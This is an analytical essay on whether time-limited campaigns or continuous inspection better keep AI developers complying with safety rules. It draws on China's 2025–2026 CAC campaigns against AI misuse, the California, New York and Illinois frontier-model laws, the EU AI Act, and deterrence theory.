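# Campaign or continuous enforcement: which keeps AI developers complying with safety rules

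## What enforcement style means, and what AI developers must comply with

Enforcement style is how a regulator spreads its checks and penalties over time and across firms, and how hard and how publicly it acts. Regulators can enforce the same rule in very different styles, and AI already has two cases near the extremes. One is a campaign, which is a time-limited, centrally driven burst of inspection and punishment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of generative AI services, launched it in April 2026 against misuse of AI. By early July the CAC and its local offices had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the AI monthly of the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree, and the CAC was moving on to a second list of problems. The other case is in the United States, where Anthropic, the developer of the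 Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic likened them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks.

METR is not a regulator, and Anthropic let METR's staff in voluntarily. But governments that want AI developers to follow safety rules face the same choice between occasional bursts of enforcement and a constant presence.

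### Five choices

*The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), a book chapter on Chinese regulation, describes long periods of lax enforcement interrupted by short, intense campaigns. In the lax periods, inspectors visit rarely, sanctions are weak, and the regulated firms have a lot of influence. During a campaign, inspections multiply, sanctions get tougher, and central authorities monitor the local officials who enforce the rules. Campaigns focus on politically salient targets, sometimes after a scandal. The chapter also finds campaign-style enforcement in Western countries.

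That description combines several features that a regulator can choose separately. Timing is whether checks arrive in bursts or at a steady rate. Predictability is whether a firm knows beforehand when a check will come and what it will cover. A tax office that audits the same number of firms every month but picks them by lot is steady and unpredictable. A crackdown, meaning an announced and temporary rise in scrutiny, can be a burst whose start date firms know in advance. Breadth is how many firms and how many rules the checks cover. Severity ranges from a phone call to taking a product off the market, and publicity is whether anyone besides the firm and the regulator learns the result.

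Some enforcement is neither a campaign nor continuous inspection. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the enforcement is narrow, severe and almost impossible to predict.

The word "periodic" can also mislead, because it can suggest a campaign even when it describes something routine, such as an annual audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Developers know when to expect the audit, and officials don't have to mobilise an agency for it.

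Continuous enforcement can be mild. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, as the law firm WSGR noted in its August 2026 alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*. These can continue indefinitely without a fine. Continuous schemes can also include irregular checks. ARI's blueprint for "continuous examination" relies mainly on scheduled reviews, but an incident report or a whistleblower can trigger an extra examination at any time.

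### When a firm complies

The simplest account of why enforcement works is a piece of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator detects a violation and penalises it, *F* the size of the penalty, and *c* the cost of complying. A firm that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* ≥ *c*

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI models, provides a real example of *F*, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose, using invented numbers for the rest, that complying costs a developer $200,000 a month. Suppose also that every violation draws the maximum penalty and that a court would count each month of breach as a separate violation, though the statute does not settle how to count. The developer then complies if *p*, the chance of a penalty each month, is at least 0.2. If *p* is 0.1, the expected penalty is only $100,000 a month,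 so breaking the rules is cheaper.

If *p* rises in proportion to the regulator's effort, the same total effort can produce different compliance depending on its timing. A steady regulator keeps *p* at 0.2 all year, which is just enough to make the developer comply for all twelve months. A campaigning regulator raises *p* to 0.5 for four months and lets it fall to 0.05 for the other eight, which also averages 0.2. A developer that can switch compliance on and off will comply during the four months, when a violation costs an expected $500,000, and stop for the other eight, when it costs an expected $50,000.

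A good deal depends on whether a company can turn its safety work on and off. It may not be able to if compliance means hiring a safety team or building a testing system that no sensible company would dismantle and rebuild every year. In that case, only the yearly totals matter. Under the campaign, the developer faces $2.4 million in expected penalties against $2.4 million in costs, the same as under the steady regulator, and it complies all year either way. With a smaller budget, the campaign can even work better, since a steady *p* of 0.1 would not deter this developer in any month.

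The size of the penalty matters as much as the timing. California's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so a 1 in 1,500 chance of the full fine would be enough to justify spending €200,000 on compliance. Smaller companies that train equally powerful models must also report serious incidents under the California law, but its civil-penalty clause covers only large developers, so *F* is zero for smaller companies under that clause.

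The condition omits reasons to comply other than avoiding penalties. When the California Legislature passed its law, it found that the major developers had already created and published safety frameworks voluntarily. No state statute then required them, so *p* × *F* was zero and the formula predicts that no developer would have published one. The developers may have been protecting their reputations, following a norm among engineers, or hoping to head off stricter rules, but the finding does not show which. The legislature also found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient reporting, so whatever the motive was, it did not work equally well on all of them.

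No value of *p* or *F* helps a firm that does not know how to comply. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended starting with high-level principles under close oversight and moving towards specific rules later, because they assumed that many safety practices for advanced AI were still nascent and that regulators had limited expertise and access to information. A developer can hardly estimate *p* under a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", because *p* depends on how the regulator will interpret it. Sometimes penalising compliant firms by mistake also weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much compliance lowers the chance of a penalty, and that reduction may then be much less than *p*.

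### What enforcement figures count

Figures about enforcement tend to run together what the regulator did, whether firms follow the rule, and whether anyone is safer.

The CAC's total of 14,000 products measures enforcement activity. We can't use it to determine whether compliance rose without knowing how many products officials checked and what share broke the rules before and after the campaign. A larger total next year could result from more violations, more inspectors or a broader definition of a violation. Similarly, an absence of fines might mean either that every developer complies or that nobody has checked.

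An audit measures compliance more directly. In Illinois, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. But much of what the auditor checks is a document that the developer wrote. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let the developer write its own safety framework, which covers, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. All three make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives a cautious company lawyer some reason to promise less, since a framework whose thresholds no model will ever reach is easy to follow.

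For this reason, ARI distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its published framework (compliance assurance) from checking whether that framework meets a minimum government standard (adequacy assurance). It objects that current state laws do not guarantee adequacy. ARI is campaigning for a federal law of its own design, but the texts of the state laws support this objection.

Even an adequate framework does not guarantee safety, because the standard may be wrong or out of date. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can age quickly and encourage box-ticking. A developer can also break the law without making anyone less safe, for example by containing a serious incident well but reporting it to California on the sixteenth day instead of the fifteenth. Actual safety is also by far the hardest of these things to measure. The state laws define a catastrophic risk in terms of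 a single incident that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody can sensibly compare the number of such events before and after a crackdown.

### Who owes what in December 2026

The regulated firms fall into two groups of very unequal size. The smaller is what ARI calls a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and they place most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers. The larger group is the thousands of businesses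 that build chatbots, image generators and other applications, usually on somebody else's model. A government could plausibly station an examiner at every frontier developer but not for every app in a Chinese app store, so some of the difference in enforcement style between countries may simply reflect whom each regulator is trying to reach.

In the EU, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most powerful ones, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect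 the models against cyberattack. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

European application makers have less to do for now because a recent amendment, according to WSGR, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Businesses must already tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. For systems on the market before August 2026, the grace period for marking ended on 2 December 2026.

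The main duties China places on AI developers are filing and labelling. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in its metadata. Foreign companies also file. Merits & Tree reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing, including Apple's and Samsung's. The targets of the 2026 campaign included failures to file and failures to label.

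The binding rules on frontier AI safety in the United States come from three states, and only California's law is in force as of December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that takes effect on the same day as New York's but delays some obligations for another year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

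The three laws share much of their wording. Each requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to release a transparency report with every new frontier model. Every three months by default, these developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Each law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

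| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
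| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check compliance. The California and New York statutes do not themselves provide for inspections or state testing of models. Officials in those two states will learn of violations mostly from the developer's own filings, from employees who speak up, or from the news, so *p* may be very low for a violation that stays inside the company.

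## The case for campaigns

Routine inspection may change nothing when a regulator can check only a few of the firms it oversees. Each firm knows that a visit is unlikely, and local officials may have their own reasons not to inspect. Defenders of campaigns argue that, in this situation, a short burst of effort can make firms comply when the same effort spread over the year would not, and that it can force reluctant officials to enforce the law.

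### How a Chinese campaign runs

Chinese campaigns follow a fairly standard procedure, as van Rooij (2005) showed in *China's War on Graft*. National leaders choose which laws the campaign will enforce, pick the agencies that will take part and prepare the main policy documents. Sometimes they first change the law to allow harsher punishment. Agencies that normally work separately then work together. In 1989, for example, courts, prosecutors, police and supervisory departments coordinated a short drive against corruption that gave offenders two and a half months to confess in return for lighter punishment.

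Campaigns set short-term targets that are easy to count, such as double the usual number of inspections and penalties, according to *Governance by uncertainty* (van der Kamp, 2023). Local officials carry out the work, report their progress to the level above and are sometimes inspected themselves. Telephone hotlines collect complaints from the public, and the authorities publicise model cases. Campaigns can be very large, as when China closed about 60,000 small, heavily polluting enterprises in the summer of 1996. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* describes campaigns that begin unpredictably, punish quickly and harshly, and then "gradually fizzle out".

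Van Rooij thinks local officials probably cooperate because their superiors begin to use the campaign's aims when evaluating, rewarding and disciplining them. A campaign can still have the wrong aims. After 1997, Chinese prosecutors brought more corruption cases involving large sums or senior officials, but fewer cases overall, and perceived corruption did not fall.

Western governments do something similar in a crisis. Van Rooij compares the Chinese campaigns with Prohibition, the Red Scare and the War on Drugs in the United States, when politicians passed stricter laws and pushed for tougher enforcement. None of these makes a good case for campaigns. Announced police crackdowns on speeding or drunk driving, which need no political movement behind them, are a milder comparison and a more useful one for regulators.

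### Money, staff and authority

To explain why a campaign might succeed where routine enforcement has failed, *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2015) starts with decoupling, organisation theorists' term for adopting a rule on paper and carrying on as before. A Chinese city might officially support Beijing's pollution limits because it needs Beijing's approval, but not enforce them because it relies on taxes from its factories.

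In their account, a campaign closes this gap through resource mobilisation, which brings extra money, staff and incentives to a neglected problem, and power redistribution, which sets up a clear hierarchy so that officials know whose orders come first. In the condition *p* × *F* ≥ *c*, extra inspectors raise the chance of detecting a violation, a clear hierarchy raises the chance that detection leads to a penalty, and incentives can lower the cost of complying. Van der Kamp found that during a campaign, electricity agencies that normally ignore the local environmental bureau agree to cut off the polluters it identifies, and business bureaus that normally protect polluters refuse them licences.

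Liu and colleagues tested their account on the energy-saving and emission-reduction policy in China's 11th Five-Year Plan (2006–2010). They found that campaign-style enforcement can improve compliance when it provides incentives and establishes a clear order of political authority. The finding therefore gives little support to a campaign that consists only of extra inspections. Officials could also measure the policy's results in energy use and emissions, but AI safety has no comparable measure.

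### Firms that inspectors are afraid of

Redistributing power matters most where the regulated firms are stronger than the regulator. Van Rooij studied inspectors in Kunming for *Regulating Land and Pollution in China* (2006). The vice-director of one enforcement agency told van Rooij that he had made "at least 187 enemies" by punishing 187 violations that year, and that worry sometimes kept him awake.

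Van Rooij also watched an inspector deal with a construction company that had committed three violations on a prestigious project. The inspector forgave two of them, partly because the company was acting on the city government's orders. He fined it the legal minimum of 5,000 RMB for the third, when he could have charged 50,000. He explained afterwards that he wanted violators to feel he had done them a favour. Inspectors in Kunming almost never closed a polluting factory that employed many people.

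A campaign gives such an inspector a superior to blame. Shen, Wang and Zhang argue that campaigns are necessary to weaken firms' bargaining power when special interests have captured the bureaucracy. In support, their data on Chinese industrial firms show that those that contributed more committed more violations before the central government began its waves of environmental campaigns, but not afterwards. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* reports the same pattern and also shows that economically influential firms had faced fewer penalties before the central inspections, despite violating more standards. Those inspections recurred, so the evidence supports repeated campaigns more than a single one.

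This argument could apply to AI developers. A city that depends on one large technology company for jobs and taxes has much the same reasons to be lenient as a city with one large paper mill. But a campaign helps only if the people who order it depend less on the company than the people who normally enforce the rules do. National politicians who regard their leading AI developer as a strategic asset may be no more willing to punish it than the city is.

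### The arithmetic of a crackdown

Another argument for campaigns is that regulators have too few inspectors, which can be true even where officials are neither corrupt nor afraid to enforce the rules. According to Feng's *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward* (2019), Wang Huning, a Fudan University academic who later joined the Politburo Standing Committee, wrote in 1990 that China used campaigns because governing such a large society took more resources than it had. Some Chinese agencies have been small. In a 2021 column for Bloomberg Opinion, the law professor Angela Zhang put the staff of China's antitrust authority in Beijing at fewer than 50, compared with more than 800 officials at the European Commission.

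The economics of deterrence explains why scarce inspectors should work in bursts. In an invented example, each of 100 firms would pay 3 to comply and a fine of 10 if an inspector caught it violating. Inspections always detect violations, so a firm complies if its chance of inspection is at least 0.3, where the expected fine for violating (0.3 × 10 = 3) equals the cost of complying.

The regulator can carry out 15 inspections. If it picks 15 of the 100 firms at random, each firm faces a 0.15 chance of inspection and an expected fine of 1.5, so none of them complies. If the regulator instead publishes a list of 50 firms and announces that it will choose all 15 from that list, each listed firm faces a 0.3 chance of inspection and an expected fine of 3, so all 50 comply. The other 50 know that they won't be inspected and keep violating, as they would have if the regulator had picked from all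 100 firms.

| Inspections available | Firms that comply if the regulator spreads inspections evenly | Firms that comply if it aims them at a named group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | 0 | 50 |
| 24 | 0 | 80 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 |

Spreading 30 inspections evenly gives every firm a 0.3 chance of inspection, which deters them all, so the crackdown has no advantage. Raising the fine to 20 would have the same effect, because a 0.15 chance would then be enough and the original 15 inspections would deter all 100 firms without any list. The crackdown is therefore useful to a regulator that can't raise its budget or its fines.

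Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, worked out a general rule for when to inspect some people more heavily than others. Let *G*(*x*) be the share of people whose gain from breaking the law is at most *x*. If everyone faces a chance *p* of paying a fine *F*, the share who break the law is 1 − *G*(*pF*). When that curve is convex, meaning that each extra inspection deters fewer people than the last, the regulator should inspect everyone at the same rate. When part of the curve is not convex, the regulator may do better by dividing people into two groups and inspecting one more heavily, and it never needs more than two groups.

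The 100 firms are an extreme case because they are identical, so they all comply once the chance of inspection reaches 0.3, and none do below it. Suppose instead that complying costs half of them 1 and the other half 6, and the regulator can't tell which are which. With the fine still at 10, the low-cost firms comply when the chance of inspection reaches 0.1, and the high-cost firms only when it reaches 0.6. Fifteen inspections spread over all 100 firms give each a 0.15 chance of inspection, so the 50 low-cost firms comply. Aiming those inspections at a random list of 50 firms raises the chance to 0.3 for firms on the list, but only the low-cost ones among them comply, an average of 25, so the crackdown halves compliance.

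The best plan in this case is a mixture. The regulator puts 10 randomly chosen firms on a list and inspects each with a probability of 0.6, and inspects each of the other 90 with a probability of 0.1, which uses 6 + 9 = 15 inspections. In total 55 firms comply: all 10 on the list and the 45 others that can comply cheaply. A crackdown can therefore work better when it adds to routine inspection than when it replaces it.

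The theory also requires that people know which group they are in and cannot easily change groups. In Eeckhout and colleagues' example, the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and people cannot change their eye colour. A small app developer that can relaunch its chatbot under another company's name might escape a crackdown easily.

The evidence comes from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced some of their speed checks in newspapers, on the radio and on the internet. They gave the section of highway and a six-hour period, but not the exact place or the direction of traffic. The records for 2000 to 2003 covered 6.5 million vehicles. On the two main highways, a driver's estimated chance of passing a radar machine was 20 to 24 percent during an announced check and less than 2 percent otherwise.

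Announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 5 to 15.5 percent on one main highway and by 8 to 9.6 percent on the other, after adjustment for traffic, the day of the week and similar factors. These are modest effects. On the first highway, only about 3 percent of drivers were speeding when there was no announcement, so the reduction was at most half a percentage point.

The police also behaved much as the theory predicts. As annual speeding tickets rose from about 34,000 in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002, they announced far more checks but kept the chance of detection during each check roughly the same. Still, the data cannot directly show that the curve has the shape that makes crackdowns worthwhile, because the police used essentially only two levels of checking. Drivers also choose their speed anew on every trip, so they are a better model for a company that can switch compliance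 on and off than for one that must build a safety team.

### Five developers instead of a hundred firms

With only five frontier developers, most of the case for campaigns based on scarce inspections disappears. If each developer still needs a 0.3 chance of inspection to comply, two random inspections a year are enough, since they give each a chance of 0.4. The 15 inspections that could not deter 100 firms would allow three visits to every developer. Spreading inspections evenly fails only if the regulator can manage no more than one a year, which gives each developer at most a 0.2 chance. With one inspection, the regulator could name three of the five developers and inspect one of those at random. Each of the three would then face a one-in-three chance and comply.

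A regulator that is short of expert time might be able to do only one thorough examination a year. Checking whether an app labels its AI-generated images may take minutes, but examining whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon might occupy a government's few specialists for months. If an office has 15 months of expert time a year and a proper examination uses all of it, the office can do only one, however few companies it oversees. Hiring a second team would remove the problem if the office could find enough specialists.

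The regulator could also concentrate on subjects rather than companies. Eeckhout and colleagues discuss similar work by the economist Edward Lazear on school exams, in which a teacher who cannot test everything tells students which part of the syllabus the exam will cover. An AI regulator with few experts might announce that it will examine all five developers' protection against cyberattack this year. Developers would then have a reason to neglect everything else. Eeckhout and colleagues would instead tell students that the other material is less likely to be tested, so that they still have some reason to study it.

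Another kind of targeting could work with a handful of companies. Law professors Lemos and Stein (2010) proposed that enforcers concentrate on the worst violators. For example, if the police announce that they will stop the fastest cars, every driver wants to avoid being among them. No driver can be sure how fast the others will drive, so they all slow down, in what Lemos and Stein call a "cascaded retreat". A regulator could similarly promise to examine whichever frontier developer looks least safe. But it would first have to rank the developers' safety practices, which is much harder than ranking cars by speed.

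The argument about powerful firms still holds when there are fewer of them, since an inspector can fear five companies as easily as a hundred. Pressure from above may help if a frontier regulator is afraid to act, but if it only lacks enough inspectors for five companies, hiring more is simpler.

### Punishing firms that obeyed the law

The most serious objections come from China's campaigns against pollution. In February 2015, inspectors found major violations at 13 of the 15 largest companies in the city of Linyi, and the environment ministry summoned the mayor. Five days later, the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production. At midnight the authorities cut off electricity to a whole industrial park, including companies that regulators had verified as compliant. They later ordered 412 more factories to reduce output.

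Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* describes the case as an example of blunt force regulation, in which the state applies the same crude restrictions to everyone, including firms that comply, uses highly coercive methods to get immediate results, and does not explain its choice of targets. A senior official in Linyi estimated that the measures eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to defaults on 100 billion RMB (about $15 billion) of business loans.

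Defenders can reply that fine-particle pollution in Linyi fell by 25 percent between January and May 2015. If that figure simply compares the two months, some of the drop may be seasonal, because winter air in northern China is usually dirtier. The national evidence is stronger. Between 2010 and 2015, 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities forced factories in highly polluting industries to stop or cut production, and van der Kamp found that these measures reduced pollution more than conventional regulation did.

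She also explains why leaders might choose such a crude method. Beijing can easily see whether a city has stopped production, but would struggle to check whether local inspectors are measuring each factory's emissions correctly. On this view, leaders use blunt punishment to control officials who might otherwise protect polluters. She doubts that scarce resources explain the choice, because the Chinese state is wealthy, has hired many more environmental staff and has installed automatic emissions monitors at its major industrial polluters.

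Punishing firms whether or not they comply weakens deterrence, just as mistaken penalties do. In the 100-firm example, let *q* be the chance that a campaign imposes the same penalty on a firm that complies. For a listed firm, even a *q* of 0.05 reduces the benefit of complying, (*p* − *q*) × *F*, from 3 to 2.5. That is less than the cost of complying, which is 3, so all 50 listed firms stop complying. A government would weaken deterrence in the same way if it blocked the release of new AI models regardless of how carefully their developers had tested them.

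For her 2023 article, van der Kamp interviewed 35 representatives of Chinese businesses. One owned a profitable factory in southern China and had invested in pollution control. The government first made the factory stop for 10 days, then for one week a month, then for two days out of every three. The owner lost orders, could hardly afford to run the pollution equipment and was considering a move to Southeast Asia. In Jiangsu province, temporary shutdowns covered whole regions, with no exemption for compliant chemical companies.

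These businesses had long expected occasional campaigns, and the more compliant ones welcomed regular inspection. They objected to repeatedly facing both at once, because then neither compliance nor political connections protected them. Van der Kamp's records for 283 cities suggest that this combination was common. In all but two of the years from 2009 to 2017, at least a fifth of the cities used both campaigns and regular enforcement against polluters.

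One remedy is to exempt firms that can show they comply. During heavy air pollution emergencies, Hebei province promised not to stop, restrict, inspect or disturb the companies and projects on its "positive list", which had 1,640 entries by the time of Feng's essay. To join, a company had to meet emissions standards and other strict conditions, and the province revised the list every six months. Such a list brings *q* back towards zero for the firms on it and gives others a reason to qualify. But officials must know which firms comply before the campaign begins, and they can learn that only through routine monitoring.

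### Campaigns and the rule of law

Chinese scholars have also objected to campaigns on legal grounds. Qi Fanhua, a professor of public administration whose views Feng summarises, argued that punishing the same violation more harshly during a campaign is unfair, and that rules lose authority once they become flexible. In one extreme case, the 1983 "Strike Hard" campaign against crime, China suspended the right to appeal a death sentence to the Supreme People's Court, according to van Rooij.

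One reply is that ordinary enforcement may not have been upholding the law either. Biddulph, Cooney and Zhu (2012) studied China's 2004 to 2007 campaign against employers' chronic failure to pay wages, and examined the role of such campaigns in developing the legal system. A worker who has not been paid for months gains little from equal treatment if officials enforce the wage law against no one.

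A crackdown also does not have to involve harsher or less lawful punishment. The Belgian police set their schedule at least a month ahead, and an announcement changed a driver's chance of getting a ticket but not the speed limit. Courts can also limit abuses. Zhang noted in her Bloomberg Opinion column that American and European regulators have run orchestrated campaigns too, but under scrutiny from judges and the press, whereas companies in China rarely challenge the antitrust authority.

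Even a lawful crackdown is somewhat unfair, because a firm on the list is more likely to be inspected than an equally risky firm that isn't. The Belgian police rotated their checks among roads and times, and Eeckhout and colleagues suggest that they did so to share the burden fairly. An AI regulator could share it by choosing the firms on its list at random each year.

Even Qi thought an immediate ban on campaigns would be impossible and irrational. He would keep them for sudden emergencies such as floods and epidemics, and leave ongoing problems such as food safety and environmental protection to routine government. By that test, a regulator might run a campaign after a serious AI incident to find out quickly whether other developers' models have the same flaw. Yearly audits and incident reports would stay with its permanent staff.

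## China's AI campaigns and how developers responded

The most direct evidence on campaigns against AI products comes from China, where the CAC ran one in 2025 and another in 2026. Developers there must complete any required security assessment and filing before launch, whether or not a campaign is under way. Both campaigns targeted products that had skipped this step.

### Filing before launch

A company that offers its own model to the public files with the CAC nationally. If a company's app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers with the CAC's local office instead. Once the product is live, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. An app store or an inspector can therefore spot a missing number without testing the product.

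The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered by 31 October 2026. In March 2025, only 346 services had filed, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The pace of filing rose sharply during 2026.

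| 2026 | Newly filed services | Newly registered apps or functions |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 |
| March–April | 72 | 49 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

The first two rows come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its follow-up. The July–August row comes from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The May–June row is the difference between the running totals.

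The 2026 campaign began on 30 April, and its first phase targeted services that had not filed. New filings then rose from 72 to 120 in two months. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services filed in 2025, an average of about 74 every two months. Filings stayed high in September and October, after the four-month campaign had ended.

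These figures are more useful than most because they count companies that did what the rule requires, not punishments by officials, but they don't show that the campaign caused the rise. A security assessment takes time, so some of the companies that completed filing in May or June may well have started before the campaign. More companies may also have had products to file. Of the 133 services filed in September and October, three ran on phones and one simulated human interaction, so new kinds of service explain little of the increase. To measure compliance, we would also need to know how many unfiled services were still operating, and the CAC's notice gives no estimate.

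### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

The CAC calls its special campaigns to clean up the internet *Qinglang*, or "Clear and Bright". The 2025 campaign against AI misuse started on 30 April and lasted three months. Its first phase included action on unfiled products, face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, and unlabelled AI content. The Shanghai office penalised three apps that had launched without completing the required procedure. Officials in Zhejiang province ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment.

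By 20 June 2025, the authorities had handled more than 3,500 violations involving AI products, Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) describes the same 3,500 as products, including mini-programs, apps and agents. An agent here can be a small chatbot with its own profile on a larger platform, so officials can remove many agents without closing any company's service.

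Local figures make the national total harder to interpret. Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 agents by 12 June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If officials counted the same way everywhere, Shanghai accounted for roughly three quarters of the national total. Platforms in Zhejiang had intercepted more than 25.5 million pieces of content and user queries, about 26 times the number of items the CAC reported removing nationwide. The Zhejiang figure must measure something different, perhaps every query that an automatic filter blocked.

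The 2026 campaign was longer and had a wider range of targets. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists the targets of the first phase as missing filings, weak security review, unsafe training data, data poisoning (planting harmful or misleading material in a model's training data) and poor labelling. The second phase targeted harmful content, such as misinformation, impersonation and material that violates the rights of minors.

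| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| AI products, websites and apps | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | About 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The CAC also reported that more than 1,300 AI goods were withdrawn from sale and nine open-source datasets were taken down in the first phase of its 2026 campaign (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026).

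The Chinese statement, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), attributes the September figures to the campaign's second phase, and Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) reports the two phases separately. Xinhua's English report, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), presents the figures as the results of the campaign, without mentioning the first phase. They can't be running totals, because 2,400 websites and apps is far fewer than the 14,000 products the CAC announced in July.

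The figures from the two phases add up to about 16,400 products, 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts. This total is rough because officials may have acted against the same account in both phases, and because the July figure explicitly includes agents while the September figure does not. The CAC gave no combined total in September and described its second-phase figures as results so far.

Most of the 14,000 products in the first phase can't have been on the CAC's register, which had 988 filed services and 598 registered apps at the end of June. Even if officials had acted against all of them, more than 12,000 other products would remain. Some of these were probably unfiled apps, and others were probably agents on someone else's platform. Either way, we can learn little from the figure about the companies that train China's leading models.

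### What the developers changed

The CAC's July statement does name several of those companies. Huawei added a special check of filing and labelling to its app store. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its digital fingerprinting, which recognises copies of known material. Zhipu built a model to review content in several media and began cross-checking conversations in which a user's intent reverses after several turns. MiniMax was identifying and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection and preparation to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models.

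Huawei's change may matter most for enforcement, because an app store can refuse an unfiled app before anyone downloads it. During the second phase, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also set stricter entry rules for developers and retested apps already in their stores. These four phone makers were doing continuous checks that the CAC would have struggled to do itself.

According to the CAC, the companies behind four of China's main chatbots tightened their review of training text, restricted prohibited outputs and did more to apply the labelling rules. The chatbots were ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot.

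All these accounts come from the regulator, which had an interest in showing that its campaign worked. It published no test results from before and after the campaign, so we don't know whether DeepSeek's models became harder to poison or how many phishing requests MiniMax's filters missed. Some of the work may already have been under way, since a company that sells access to its model has commercial reasons to stop criminals from using it.

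### Routine patrols inside a campaign

During the four-month campaign, local offices used a range of methods beyond sending out more inspectors. Beijing's office linked platforms' self-inspections with routine patrols, software screening for violations and follow-up of leads. Guangdong combined technical patrols with human review, on-site supervision and summonses to company representatives. Zhejiang told developers to test their models repeatedly after changes, and in the second phase it advised major platforms individually on compliance.

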